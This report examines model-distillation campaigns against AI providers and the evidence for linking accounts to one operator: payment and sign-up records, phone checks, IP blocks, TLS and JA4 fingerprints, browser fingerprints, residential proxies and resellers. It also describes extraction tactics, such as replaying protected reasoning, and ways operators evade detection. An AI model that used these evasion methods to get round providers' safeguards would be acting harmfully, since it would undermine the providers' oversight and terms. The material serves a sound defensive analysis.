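| Moonshot's relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

These averages are calculated as if every account was active for the whole period. If some accounts were banned early, the remaining ones were busier than the table suggests. The Zhipu average is also based on the assumption that the 273 accounts carried all of the cleaner's traffic. The OpenAI count includes only prompts that fitted the pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.

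Even so, the range is more than 400-fold. A limit of 500 requests a day would have affected Alibaba's accounts at their peak, and perhaps some of Zhipu's busier ones. A limit low enough to interfere with the Moonshot relay would also cut off anyone who used a chatbot for an afternoon. OpenAI could find the 15,000 users it suspected by 28 July only because their prompts shared a pattern. But accounts that share a pattern may not have the same operator, and OpenAI connected only the core cluster to Moonshot.

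### Accusations with fewer numbers

OpenAI had made a broader accusation in its February 2026 memo to the House committee. The Taipei Times reports that OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers, as well as the third-party routers it connected to DeepSeek's employees, and said that those employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI also accused Chinese model providers and university laboratories of using its models in ways that would help create competitors. The memo supports Anthropic's description of how campaigns work, but the news reports give no totals for accounts or exchanges, so they don't allow a comparison of scale.

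Google disclosed that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That is close to the total Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in its February announcement. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. Unlike Anthropic, it did not attribute activity to individual staff.

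In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The advisory's attribution section mostly lists the models each company allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted. For example, MiniMax allegedly took reasoning and software engineering skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model.

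The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, and the agencies may have combined several periods, but their mid-2025 end date still rules out the two American models.

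Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so distilling it doesn't require an OpenAI account. Such errors and imprecise entries don't refute the central accusation, but they make the lists poor evidence about any particular model.

### How well the evidence identifies a company

Anthropic based its attributions mainly on request metadata. If that metadata included, for example, the user names of several DeepSeek researchers, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But outsiders don't know what the metadata was, so they can't judge how easily someone could have forged it or how many accounts it covered. If it matched only ten accounts in a cluster of 5,000, it would identify the operator of the other 4,990 only if the accounts had been correctly linked to one another.

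Matching an account to an employee also does not prove that the company was involved. Engineers may use a personal account, or pay a reseller, without telling their employer. The evidence against the company is stronger when senior staff appear in the data, as Anthropic says they did for Moonshot, or when the work resembles a production process, as with Alibaba's fixed instruction. OpenAI accused people working on behalf of Moonshot, which implies that it had evidence of their role, but it cited none. It told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That reason is plausible, since operators would presumably learn from any published signal how to avoid it next time, but readers have only OpenAI's word that these people were working for Moonshot.

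Product dates are weaker evidence, because Chinese developers release models so often that almost any burst of traffic will fall shortly before a launch. But dates can rule out some links between a campaign and a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the July activity against OpenAI peaked more than a week later, so whatever the operators extracted at the peak can't have helped train the released version of K3.

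The extraction technique doesn't identify the user either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek both replayed protected reasoning in new sessions, much as the users in OpenAI's case did. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes how outside researchers replayed encrypted reasoning to a weaker model that lacked newer protections. A provider that sees the technique therefore learns what the user wants, but the user could be any of several groups.

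The same researchers looked for signs of distillation in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that their observations need many caveats and that "there's no proof". A Chinese model may reason or write like Claude because its developer harvested outputs from Claude directly, or because the developer trained it on one of the openly circulating datasets of Claude outputs.

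Agreement among the accusers supports their claims, but less than it would if they had worked separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse Moonshot of extracting protected reasoning in the same summer, and Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of its February cases. But Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, and two companies that start from the same list of suspicious addresses may reach the same wrong conclusion.

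Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September and called the amount of Fable data "significant".

Anthropic wrote the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, another Claude model. Anthropic's description doesn't clearly support the claim about K3, though the government may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish.

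A company could also admit that its staff used the accounts but deny that they were harvesting. AI developers routinely compare their models with rivals'. A team that ran 50 tests of 1,000 questions each, three times, would send 150,000 requests, as many as DeepSeek's total in February. Rubric-based grading also fits this explanation, because developers use strong models both to mark test answers and to produce scores for training. It is harder to see why an evaluation would need Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished responses or to rewrite sensitive questions for a censor.

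Large request totals don't rule out ordinary work. If 10,000 engineers each ran a coding agent that made 300 requests a day, they would match Alibaba's daily peak of 3 million. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude for research and internal infrastructure as well as distillation. But staff use is a poor explanation for the bulk of Alibaba's traffic, because Anthropic found an instruction in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags, and engineers who want working code have little reason to ask for that every time. The case for harvesting is therefore stronger where Anthropic described the prompts than where it gave only a total. Ordinary staff use wouldn't be distillation, though it would still break Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic doesn't sell to these companies.

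Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply. After Kratsios's accusation, China's Ministry of Commerce issued a statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread is true but doesn't answer the complaint, which is about distillation without permission, through accounts opened under false identities. The ministry gave no evidence for its denial, and outsiders can't test it any better than they can test the accusations.

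The proof needed to attribute a campaign depends on how the attribution will be used. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", and the article concludes that the public record appears to meet that standard. It also proposes later sanctions on individual researchers and engineers who took part. To impose those, the government would have to show who was behind which accounts, and Anthropic has so far kept that evidence private.

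## Payment and sign-up records

When a customer opens a paid account, the provider records details it can later search, such as the payment card, the email address or phone number, and the opening date. These records can point to a common operator before the accounts have sent many prompts. Anthropic cited shared payment methods as one sign that DeepSeek's accounts were connected. But honest customers also share cards and addresses, so the provider has to judge how unusual each match is.

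### What a provider can compare

A provider can recognise a card without storing its number. The payment processor can return a code called a card fingerprint. It derives this code from the card number, so the same card has the same code on every account. The first six to eight digits of the number also identify the issuing bank, so a provider can notice that fifty different cards came from one small bank.

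OpenAI already requires that bank to be in a country or region it supports, and customers can't buy API credits with a prepaid card, according to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*. Removing a card from an account doesn't necessarily remove the link, because past invoices stay on record, according to *How can I delete or remove my payment method*.

Customers who subscribe through a phone's app store pay Apple or Google, so the provider may never see their card. The provider can use the store account to link customers' accounts instead. OpenAI ties an Apple Account to the first ChatGPT account that used it for a subscription, and can block a purchase for a different ChatGPT account even after the first subscription expires. Customers can get around the block by subscribing on the website.

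Most of these records can match for innocent reasons:

| Record | What a match means | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Card fingerprint | One card paid for both accounts | Relatives, colleagues, an agency's clients |
| Issuing bank | The cards came from one bank or card company | All its other customers |
| Billing name and address | The customers gave the same details | Namesakes, neighbours, firms that use one registration agent |
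| Gift balance | One buyer may have bought both gift cards | Staff or students who received them |
| Email domain | The addresses end the same way | Everyone who uses that mail service |
| Phone number | One phone received both codes | Relatives, or a later owner of the number |
| Identity document | One person passed both checks | The victim, if someone stole the document |
| Registration date | The accounts opened close together | A class or office that signed up together |

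How strongly a match suggests that accounts are linked also depends on the value they share. Hundreds of accounts at an obscure domain registered last week deserve attention, while hundreds at gmail.com are normal. Apple's Hide My Email feature gives unrelated people addresses at the same domain by design. Customers who use it may have a privaterelay.appleid.com address on their account, as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* explains.

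### When a shared card is a link

Suppose n accounts share some value, such as a card or an issuing bank, and they belong to several operators who hold a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on of them. If the provider picks two of these accounts at random, the chance that they have the same operator is

P = [a₁(a₁ − 1) + a₂(a₂ − 1) + a₃(a₃ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

If one person pays for four accounts with a personal card and controls them all, then P, the chance that two accounts picked at random from that card have the same controller, is 100%. An advertising agency might have 30 accounts on its company card, ten run by its own staff and 20 run by separate clients. Only 45 of the 435 possible pairs then have the same controller, so P is about 10%.

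A shared issuing bank is usually much weaker evidence that two accounts have the same owner. Virtual-card companies let a customer create many card numbers that draw on one balance, and Alibaba's first account pool used such cards. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's accounts pay with cards from one of these companies, and a harvester controls 500 of them while 9,500 other people have one each. If two of the 10,000 accounts are picked at random, the chance that both belong to the harvester is about 0.25%, or one in 400.

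A shared card company is still useful evidence. If the provider has ten million accounts and everyone except the campaign's operator holds only one, two accounts chosen at random from the whole service have the same operator about once in 400 million tries. Sharing the card company makes a common operator a million times more likely. But a provider that banned everyone who used that company would ban 19 honest customers for every harvesting account.

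A provider can count n but doesn't know how the accounts divide among operators, and n alone can be misleading. If a reseller pays for 5,000 accounts with one card, n is large but P is 100%. Whether strangers could plausibly share the value matters more than n. Thousands of unrelated people use the same bank, but they don't normally have access to the same card.

### Registration patterns on Twitter and LinkedIn

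Social networks have dealt with bulk registration for much longer than AI providers have. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months in 2012 and 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents. Twitter gave the researchers each account's email address, login history and sign-up data.

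The merchants had avoided obvious links between accounts. They had confirmed 77% of the accounts by email, using a different address for each. They registered accounts at random hours and minutes and typically kept them for a month before selling them, so the researchers rejected registration times as a signal. Twitter's systems had suspended only 8% of the accounts that stayed inactive after purchase. The rate was higher for less careful sellers. It was 57% for sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, and 5% for merchants with their own web shops.

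The merchants' software disguised names less well. One merchant's accounts included a Wendy Hunt with the username WendyHunt5 and a Kristina Levy with KristinaLevy6, both with Hotmail addresses made of random letters and four digits. Each account looks ordinary on its own, but the two clearly follow the same pattern. Thomas and colleagues wrote a program that reduced each name, username and email address to its sequence of capitals, lowercase letters and digits, noted which parts repeated, and grouped accounts with the same structure. It then checked how the accounts had been registered, including the time taken to complete the form, which was no more than a second for one merchant's software.

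The researchers ran the method on a year of Twitter registrations and flagged several million accounts. The method recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought, and they estimated that 99.99% of the flagged accounts were fraudulent.

Both figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers built the patterns from the same purchased accounts on which they measured the 95%. They estimated precision from the number of genuine users who appealed after Twitter suspended the flagged accounts, so they counted honest users who didn't appeal as fraudsters. But the error rate would be low even if it were many times higher, and a manual check of a few thousand flagged accounts before the suspensions also found very few mistakes.

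Right after the mass suspension, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought from merchants were already suspended. Two weeks later only 54% were, because the merchants had registered new ones. Some merchants had also changed their registration software during the study, and Thomas and colleagues warned that their method wasn't meant to stay accurate against merchants who knew about it.

In *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, LinkedIn researchers Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) trained a model to label an entire cluster of registrations as malicious or legitimate. Its main inputs were statistics on the text users entered, such as names, email addresses, and companies or universities. According to *Multiple Accounts Detection on Facebook* (2018), the model also used internet addresses and registration dates.

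*Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016) describes how LinkedIn grouped accounts that shared one or more characteristics, then separately scored each group as benign or malicious. Separate scoring suits sign-up data because a shared characteristic may be innocent. Forty accounts opened on the same day from one university could be a seminar, but that is a poor explanation if all forty email addresses also follow the same pattern of letters and digits.

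Neither result transfers directly to paid AI accounts. Twitter and LinkedIn accounts were free to open, so the studies didn't measure payment links. A merchant who sells accounts for four cents can't spend much effort on each, but an account with a paid subscription or thousands of dollars in credits justifies far more. Naming patterns have probably also become less useful since 2013, because an operator can now ask a language model for ten thousand varied and plausible names. Pools made up of employees' or students' real accounts have no generated names to detect.

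Accounts from one Twitter merchant matched the registration patterns of accounts from nine others, which the researchers attributed to shared software or to merchants reselling each other's accounts. Registration patterns therefore identify the person or program that created the accounts. This probably applies to AI accounts too, so pools from the same supplier could match in the same way.

### What a phone check costs

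Providers ask for a phone number partly because numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. Thomas and colleagues found Facebook accounts for sale at 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. Sellers now also offer phone verification as a separate service, using banks of SIM cards to receive the text message and passing on the code.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily index of these verification prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and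 to rules that require photo ID.

The advertised price can understate the real cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, the codes worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If a seller charged 26 cents for every attempt and only 21% worked, each verified account would cost about $1.24. Much of the difference between the sellers came from virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data showing that they come from a business service. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

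These prices are mostly for social networks, shops and messaging apps, and a number that an AI provider accepts might cost more. At these prices, an operator who needs 2,000 accounts would pay $520 for American numbers or $9,860 for Japanese ones. Over ten million exchanges, even the Japanese numbers would cost about a tenth of a cent per exchange.

### What AI providers check now

OpenAI keeps track of the phone numbers used to verify accounts. *Account, login and billing*, the index to its help pages, mentions a limit of three accounts per number for the phone check that comes before an account's first API key. An earlier version of the index included the question "Have you always blocked VoIP numbers?", which suggests that OpenAI also rejects numbers from internet phone services.

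Companies and schools can verify their web domain with OpenAI. This links an account holder to whoever controls the domain, but anyone can buy a new domain, so how much the check reveals depends on the organisation behind it. Anthropic's ID and selfie checks go further and can reveal that one person is behind several accounts, if the provider compares the documents or faces across accounts. The comparison fails when recruited strangers verify the accounts, because each account then has a different real person's document.

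According to 机器之心, OpenAI's reported November limits on paid accounts per card and device apply to Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions, and customers who exceed them see the message "Device limit reached". *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, adds that an account still counts toward the limit after the customer signs out. The article, which relies on other reports, says OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds.

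OpenAI's help pages don't confirm the limits. On 1 December the help index had no article about a cap per card or device. In November, OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* said that customers could have more than two accounts and needed a separate subscription for each one they wanted on a paid plan, but it mentioned no maximum. The reports could still be true, because a company may enforce a limit without documenting it, and the specific error message lends them some support. Some restriction on shared cards may be older than November. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *How many users can subscribe to ChatGPT using the same payment method?*, a customer had heard that OpenAI was restricting subscriptions when "too many users" paid the same way.

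Even if the reports are right, the limits may not be aimed mainly at extraction. ctsd thinks OpenAI wants to stop people from stacking several $20 subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive plan. The limits reportedly apply to subscriptions and not to API accounts, so they would affect resellers who convert subscriptions into API access more than harvesters who pay by the token.

### Where the records mislead, and what it costs to avoid them

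False links typically arise when one payer covers several independent users. OpenAI forbids customers to share an account, so a parent who pays for two children can easily end up with one card on three accounts. ctsd gives the example of agencies that keep several employees' accounts on one company card. A stolen card causes a worse error if its owner is also a customer, because the card's fingerprint links the owner's account to the thief's.

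Missed links are probably more common, because an operator can avoid sharing any of these details. Employees who use their own cards and claim the money back leave no shared payment record. Accounts that run on free credits may have no card, and the provider doesn't see the payment when a customer comes through a cloud company or an aggregator. Different cards are therefore very weak evidence that two accounts have different operators, even though a shared personal card is good evidence that they have the same one.

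Suppose an operator never reuses a phone number or email address, and bans raise the number of accounts in the ten-million-exchange campaign to 10,000. American phone verifications would cost $2,600 at the average price, and email addresses would add $40 to $300 at the Hotmail prices that Thomas and colleagues recorded. Getting a different card for each account is harder, since a virtual-card company will normally want to know who is ordering thousands of them. That company can see that the cards draw on a common balance, while the AI provider can see only that they have the same issuer.

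Identity documents are harder to replace, because each account needs another willing person, a stolen document or a convincing forgery. An operator who buys ready-made accounts also inherits the details the merchant used to sign up. If the merchant used one phone number for three accounts, the buyer can't fix that later, because OpenAI doesn't let customers change the number on an account.

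## Network, device and client traces

Each connection to a provider leaves traces of the network it came from and the software that made it, even if the operator buys a fresh card or phone number for each account. Providers can collect these traces from every account, including those with no card on file. But most of the traces describe a network or program that many people use, and a machine between the customer and the provider can replace the customer's traces with its own.

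### Addresses and the networks that own them

Every request comes from an IP address, the number the provider's server sends the response to. Phone companies, universities and cloud companies hold addresses in blocks, often of 256 consecutive addresses, and public registers list each block's owner. A provider can therefore check whether two accounts use the same address, the same block, or only blocks with the same owner.

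If two accounts' IP addresses belong to the same national phone company, that is weak evidence that the accounts are linked, because the company has millions of subscribers. Even two accounts that use the same IP address can belong to strangers. IPv4, the older address system that much of the internet still uses, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries ran out of spare ones by the early 2010s. Many internet companies now use carrier-grade NAT (network address translation), which puts many households or phones behind one public address. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address may represent hundreds or thousands of users, most of whom don't know that they share it.

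Offices and campuses share addresses too, so everyone in a dormitory may appear under the same one. A virtual private network (VPN) sends its customers' traffic through a few servers, so people in different countries can appear under the same address. Internet companies also reassign addresses, so two accounts that used one address a week apart may belong to different households.

A provider can give less weight to shared addresses if it can recognise them. Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for websites, describe a classifier that does this. Cloudflare was already running it in December 2024. They trained it on more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses that weren't widely shared. It relies more on the variety of traffic from an address than on the volume, because a thousand people sharing an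 address use many kinds of software and visit unrelated sites, while one busy program sends a lot of similar traffic.

The classifier was right for 98% of test addresses, all from blocks that weren't in its training data. Its errors were mainly VPN and proxy addresses that it misclassified as carrier-grade NAT because ordinary broadband customers used the same block. A provider that made this mistake could treat a harvester's proxy as many legitimate phone users sharing an address.

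Some internet carriers give many customers the same IP address. Website owners who use Cloudflare rate-limit these shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, although the median proportion of bot traffic is almost the same (4.8% against 4.7%). Sharing is heaviest in regions such as Africa and South Asia, which have few addresses for their many users. A provider that linked accounts by address alone would probably make more false links there.

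The owner of a block of IP addresses also shows whether a connection probably came from a data centre or a home. Data-centre traffic looks suspicious on a website meant for people at their own computers, but it's normal for an API because businesses run their programs on rented servers. Thousands of unrelated businesses rent those servers from the same few cloud companies.

### The encrypted handshake

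Before a program can send a prompt, it must agree with the provider's server on how to encrypt the connection. It starts this exchange, the TLS handshake, with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the server can reduce the message to a short code that identifies the software.

Researchers at Salesforce introduced JA3 in 2017. It calculated the code from the lists in the order they arrived, which stopped working for Chrome on 20 January 2023, when Google began to shuffle the list of optional features. *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, by Foote, Kumar and Woodson, reports that about a trillion orders are possible, so practically every connection from Chrome now has a new JA3 code.

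JA4, which the security company FoxIO launched that September, sorts the lists before hashing them. The first part of its code is readable. For one version of Chrome on Linux, that part is t13d1516h2, which stands for an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection to a named domain, with 15 encryption methods, 16 optional features and a preference for the HTTP/2 web protocol. Two shortened hashes of the lists' contents follow.

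Everyone using the same version of a popular browser can have the same JA4 code, as can programs built on the same popular library. Bocharov and Martinetti report in *Advancing Threat Intelligence* that Cloudflare analyses over 15 million different JA4 codes a day from more than 500 million user agents (the text that gives a program's name and version). That is about 33 user agents per code on average, and thousands of people may share each user agent.

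One program can also produce several JA4 codes. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports the traces that 12 automated tools and ordinary browsers left on test websites. A single version of Chrome, used by hand, produced three codes, and the most common appeared in only 45% of connections, so two connections picked at random from that browser would match at most about 42% of the time. A program's code can depend on the transport protocol and on whether the program is resuming an earlier session. Providers should therefore compare the set of codes each account produces over many connections.

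A handshake code's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the address. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, point out that neither a new address nor a false user agent changes it. They trained a model to recognise malicious bots from JA4 data and reported 98.6% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because they labelled any record with "bot" in its application name as a malicious bot and also gave the model that name as an input. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a person from a bot that controls a real copy of Chrome. A program can also imitate another program's handshake, as *Applying JEPA-Style Predictive Learning to JA4-Derived Network Fingerprints* (2026) notes, citing work from 2019.

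### Headers and client libraries

Once the connection is open, the program sends HTTP headers with each request. These short labelled fields usually include the user agent and may include a preferred language. Developers often install the provider's client library, which can add its version and the operating system. Two accounts with the same library version are usually unrelated, since thousands of developers may have installed it on the same day. A shared outdated version with an unusual set of headers is better evidence of a link, especially if dozens of accounts change to the same new version within minutes.

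Headers are easy to falsify, but a false header may contradict the other traces. If the user agent names Chrome but the handshake matches a Python library, the provider knows that the user agent is false. Fayolle and colleagues found such a contradiction in Crawl4AI, a web-crawling tool that replaced its real browser version with an older one. Everyone who uses the tool's default settings may show the same contradiction, so it identifies only the tool, which many unrelated people may use.

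Some software also leaves traces in the prompt itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, did this for about three months from March 2026, according to the website Noqta. It varied the apostrophe and the date separators in a line that gave Claude the current date. The developer Vincent Schmalbach inspected the code and found that the variation depended on the computer's time zone and the web address the customer had set for requests. A reseller's web address could therefore trigger it. A VPN made no difference, because the variation didn't depend on the IP address. Noqta reports that Anthropic called the code an experiment against account abuse and distillation, and removed it on 2 July.

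Because the marker was part of the prompt, it could pass through a reseller's server that replaced every other trace. But it had only a few possible values, so an honest programmer and a harvester, both in Shanghai and using the same reseller, could produce the same one. The marker was therefore more useful for detecting resold access than for linking accounts.

### Browsers and devices

When a customer uses a provider's website, the site can run a script that reads the screen size, time zone, graphics hardware and other settings, which together form a browser fingerprint. Programs that call an API don't normally run such scripts, so browser fingerprints mostly help with chat subscriptions and when someone opens an account on the website. To enforce a limit on paid accounts per device, like the one OpenAI reportedly introduced in November, a provider has to recognise devices, and a browser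 fingerprint is one way to do that.

How rare a browser fingerprint appears depends heavily on who took part in the study. Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024) collected data from 8,400 Americans in December 2023 for *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, which also summarises three earlier studies. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth.

| Year published | Whose browsers | Fingerprints | Share that were unique |
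|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Visitors to a privacy test site | 470,161 | 84%, or 94% with Flash or Java |
| 2016 | Visitors to another test site | 118,934 | 90% on desktops, 81% on mobiles |
| 2018 | Readers of a French news site | over 2 million | 34% |
| 2021 | Readers of the same French site | over 4 million | 81% |
| 2024 | Paid survey participants in the US | 8,400 | 60% |

People who visit a privacy test site are more likely to have unusual browsers, while readers of a French news site mostly share a language and a time zone. The 2021 study got a much higher figure than the 2018 study did on the same site, probably because it collected 216 attributes instead of 17. Browser makers have also removed some of the most revealing attributes since 2010.

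In Berke and colleagues' sample, the user agent alone was unique for only 2.8% of people, and the combination of all 13 attributes was unique for 60%. The remaining 3,300 or so people shared about 900 fingerprints, an average of between three and four people per fingerprint. Uniqueness falls as the sample grows, so the same 13 attributes would produce many more chance matches among ten million accounts.

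Researchers measure in bits how much a fingerprint narrows down the possible users. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so b bits reduce N users to about N / 2ᵇ. If fingerprint values were evenly spread, twenty bits would leave about a thousand people out of a billion, or about ten out of ten million.

Adding up the bits of separate attributes overstates the total, because many attributes depend on each other. Bacis and colleagues measured this in Chrome browsers and found, for example, that language and keyboard layout largely overlap. For two attributes X and Y, the combined information is

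H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H is the number of bits each carries on average and I is the overlap. Suppose one customer in 100 has German as their language, and the same customers have a German keyboard. Two matches then narrow the field to one in 100, while simple multiplication would give one in 10,000.

Schools and companies are an extreme case of such overlap. If a university buys 300 identical laptops and installs the same software on each, the 300 students who use them can have nearly the same fingerprint. Their traffic may also leave through one IP address, in which case several attributes match for the same innocent reason.

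A browser's fingerprint also changes over time. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which half of browsers had a different fingerprint in less than five days, and 80% in less than ten. But in the 2021 French study, more than 90% of individual attributes were unchanged after six months. So a provider will miss fewer links if it compares fingerprints attribute by attribute and accepts close matches, although it will also wrongly link more accounts that belong to different people.

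Operators can forge fingerprints too. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) describes a tool that forges them to open cloud accounts in bulk, and argues that its randomised forgeries can help defenders catch it. Fayolle and colleagues likewise found that the "stealth" modes of some tools made those tools easier to detect, because the altered settings were inconsistent with each other.

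Combining traces works well for recognising software. In a study by Fayolle and colleagues, a classifier identified the tool behind a visit 60% of the time from the IP address and its owner alone, 45% from JA4 alone, 81% from both, 93% from the browser fingerprint and 99% from all the traces together. These figures would probably be lower elsewhere, because the test visits came from the same computers and cloud services as the training visits. The classifier also identified tools rather than customers, and two customers using the same tool may look alike.

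### What two matches are worth

Suppose a provider with ten million accounts is investigating account A, which connects from a block of 256 addresses behind carrier-grade NAT. If 5,000 of the provider's accounts, including A, use that block, searching only those accounts reduces the number of candidates for a link to A from about ten million to 4,999, a factor of about 2,000.

A's handshake and headers also form a client fingerprint that one account in 10,000 has. By itself, this fingerprint would leave about 1,000 accounts across the whole service. If it is no more common in the block than elsewhere, the number of strangers in the block who share it with A should average

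4,999 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.5.

Among ten million accounts, an average of about 0.5 would match on both counts by chance, which gives a 39% or so probability of at least one chance match. If the provider finds a single account B that fits, coincidence is still a reasonable explanation, but it becomes very unlikely if the provider finds 20.

Now suppose the block also contains a reseller's server, through which A and 299 other accounts send their requests. All 300 share the server's address. They also share its handshake, and perhaps its headers, because the server opens every connection to the provider with the same software. Once the provider has matched the server's address, checking the fingerprint rules out none of the 300 accounts, instead of narrowing the field by a factor of 10,000.

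Chance doesn't explain 300 matches, but the shared server does, whether or not the accounts have a single operator. If the reseller controls all 300 accounts, they have one operator, although hundreds of customers may be writing the prompts. If the server only forwards traffic for people who hold their own accounts, as a VPN or a company's gateway does, the accounts may have 300 operators, in which case every link between them would be false.

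### Residential proxies

A reseller's server makes separate customers look alike, whereas residential proxies can make one operator's accounts appear to be in many different homes. The proxies pass traffic through home internet connections, so the provider sees a household's IP address and internet company.

Residential proxy networks need code on millions of home devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that some devices, such as cheap streaming boxes, come with the code already installed. In other cases the owner downloads an app without knowing it contains the code. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) cites research showing that web scrapers increasingly use these networks to get around bot detection. Extraction campaigns have used them too, for example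 with Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts.

Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that Google announced action on 28 January 2026 against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. Google went to court to seize domains used to control its devices, and estimated that it had reduced the network by millions of devices. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

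The effect on the wider market was limited. Google Threat Intelligence Group says proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors, effectively becoming resellers. In July, Google acted against another network, NetNut, which it estimated had at least two million devices. Many popular proxy brands were selling access to NetNut under their own names, so a customer who changed brands could still be using the same home internet connections.

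A proxy network of two million devices could give each of 5,000 accounts 400 home connections of its own, so different addresses are poor evidence that accounts have different operators. Google saw 316 threat groups use suspected NetNut addresses in a single week in June, so a shared proxy address is also poor evidence of a common operator. An honest customer of the AI provider may also live in a home whose device is used as a proxy, and their account would then share an address with a harvester's.

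A residential proxy usually forwards the encrypted connection without opening it, so the handshake, headers and any browser fingerprint still come from the customer's own software. Fayolle and colleagues recorded an example in the cloud version of BrowserUse, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Its visits came through 35 networks, and only 2% of the addresses were marked as data-centre addresses. But 98% of its connections had the same JA4 code, which no other tool in the study had.

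This would let a provider link visits whose addresses looked unrelated. But BrowserUse is a commercial service, and its customers presumably run the same code. A rare handshake is good evidence of a common operator only if the operator wrote or configured the software and doesn't offer it to others.

### Through transfer stations and cloud platforms

Transfer stations and aggregators usually remove more of the customer's traces than a residential proxy does. The customer's connection ends at the intermediary's server, which reads the request and opens a second connection to the provider. The provider then sees that server's handshake and only the headers the server forwards.

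| Trace of the customer | Through a residential proxy | Through a transfer station or aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and its owner | Replaced by a household's | Replaced by the server's or another proxy's |
| Handshake | Usually survives | Replaced by the server's |
| HTTP headers | Usually survive | Survive only if the server forwards them |
| Browser fingerprint | Usually survives | Normally absent from API traffic |
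| Text that client software adds to the prompt | Survives | Survives unless the server edits it |

An intermediary can have this effect without trying to hide anything. Many companies send their employees' requests through a gateway that controls spending and access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists fields that such a gateway must forward unchanged, and others that it may use without forwarding. A provider may therefore see one address, one handshake and few of the original headers for a company with a thousand programmers.

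Fayolle and colleagues had the same problem when they put Cloudflare's protection in front of a test site. Their server sometimes recorded Cloudflare's addresses instead of those of simple scraping programs.

A developer has less access to these traces when customers use its model through a third-party cloud platform. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, connects to Amazon and logs in with Amazon credentials. Amazon can therefore compare addresses, handshakes and devices across its customers, but Anthropic can't unless Amazon shares that data. If the cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may not see the prompts either.

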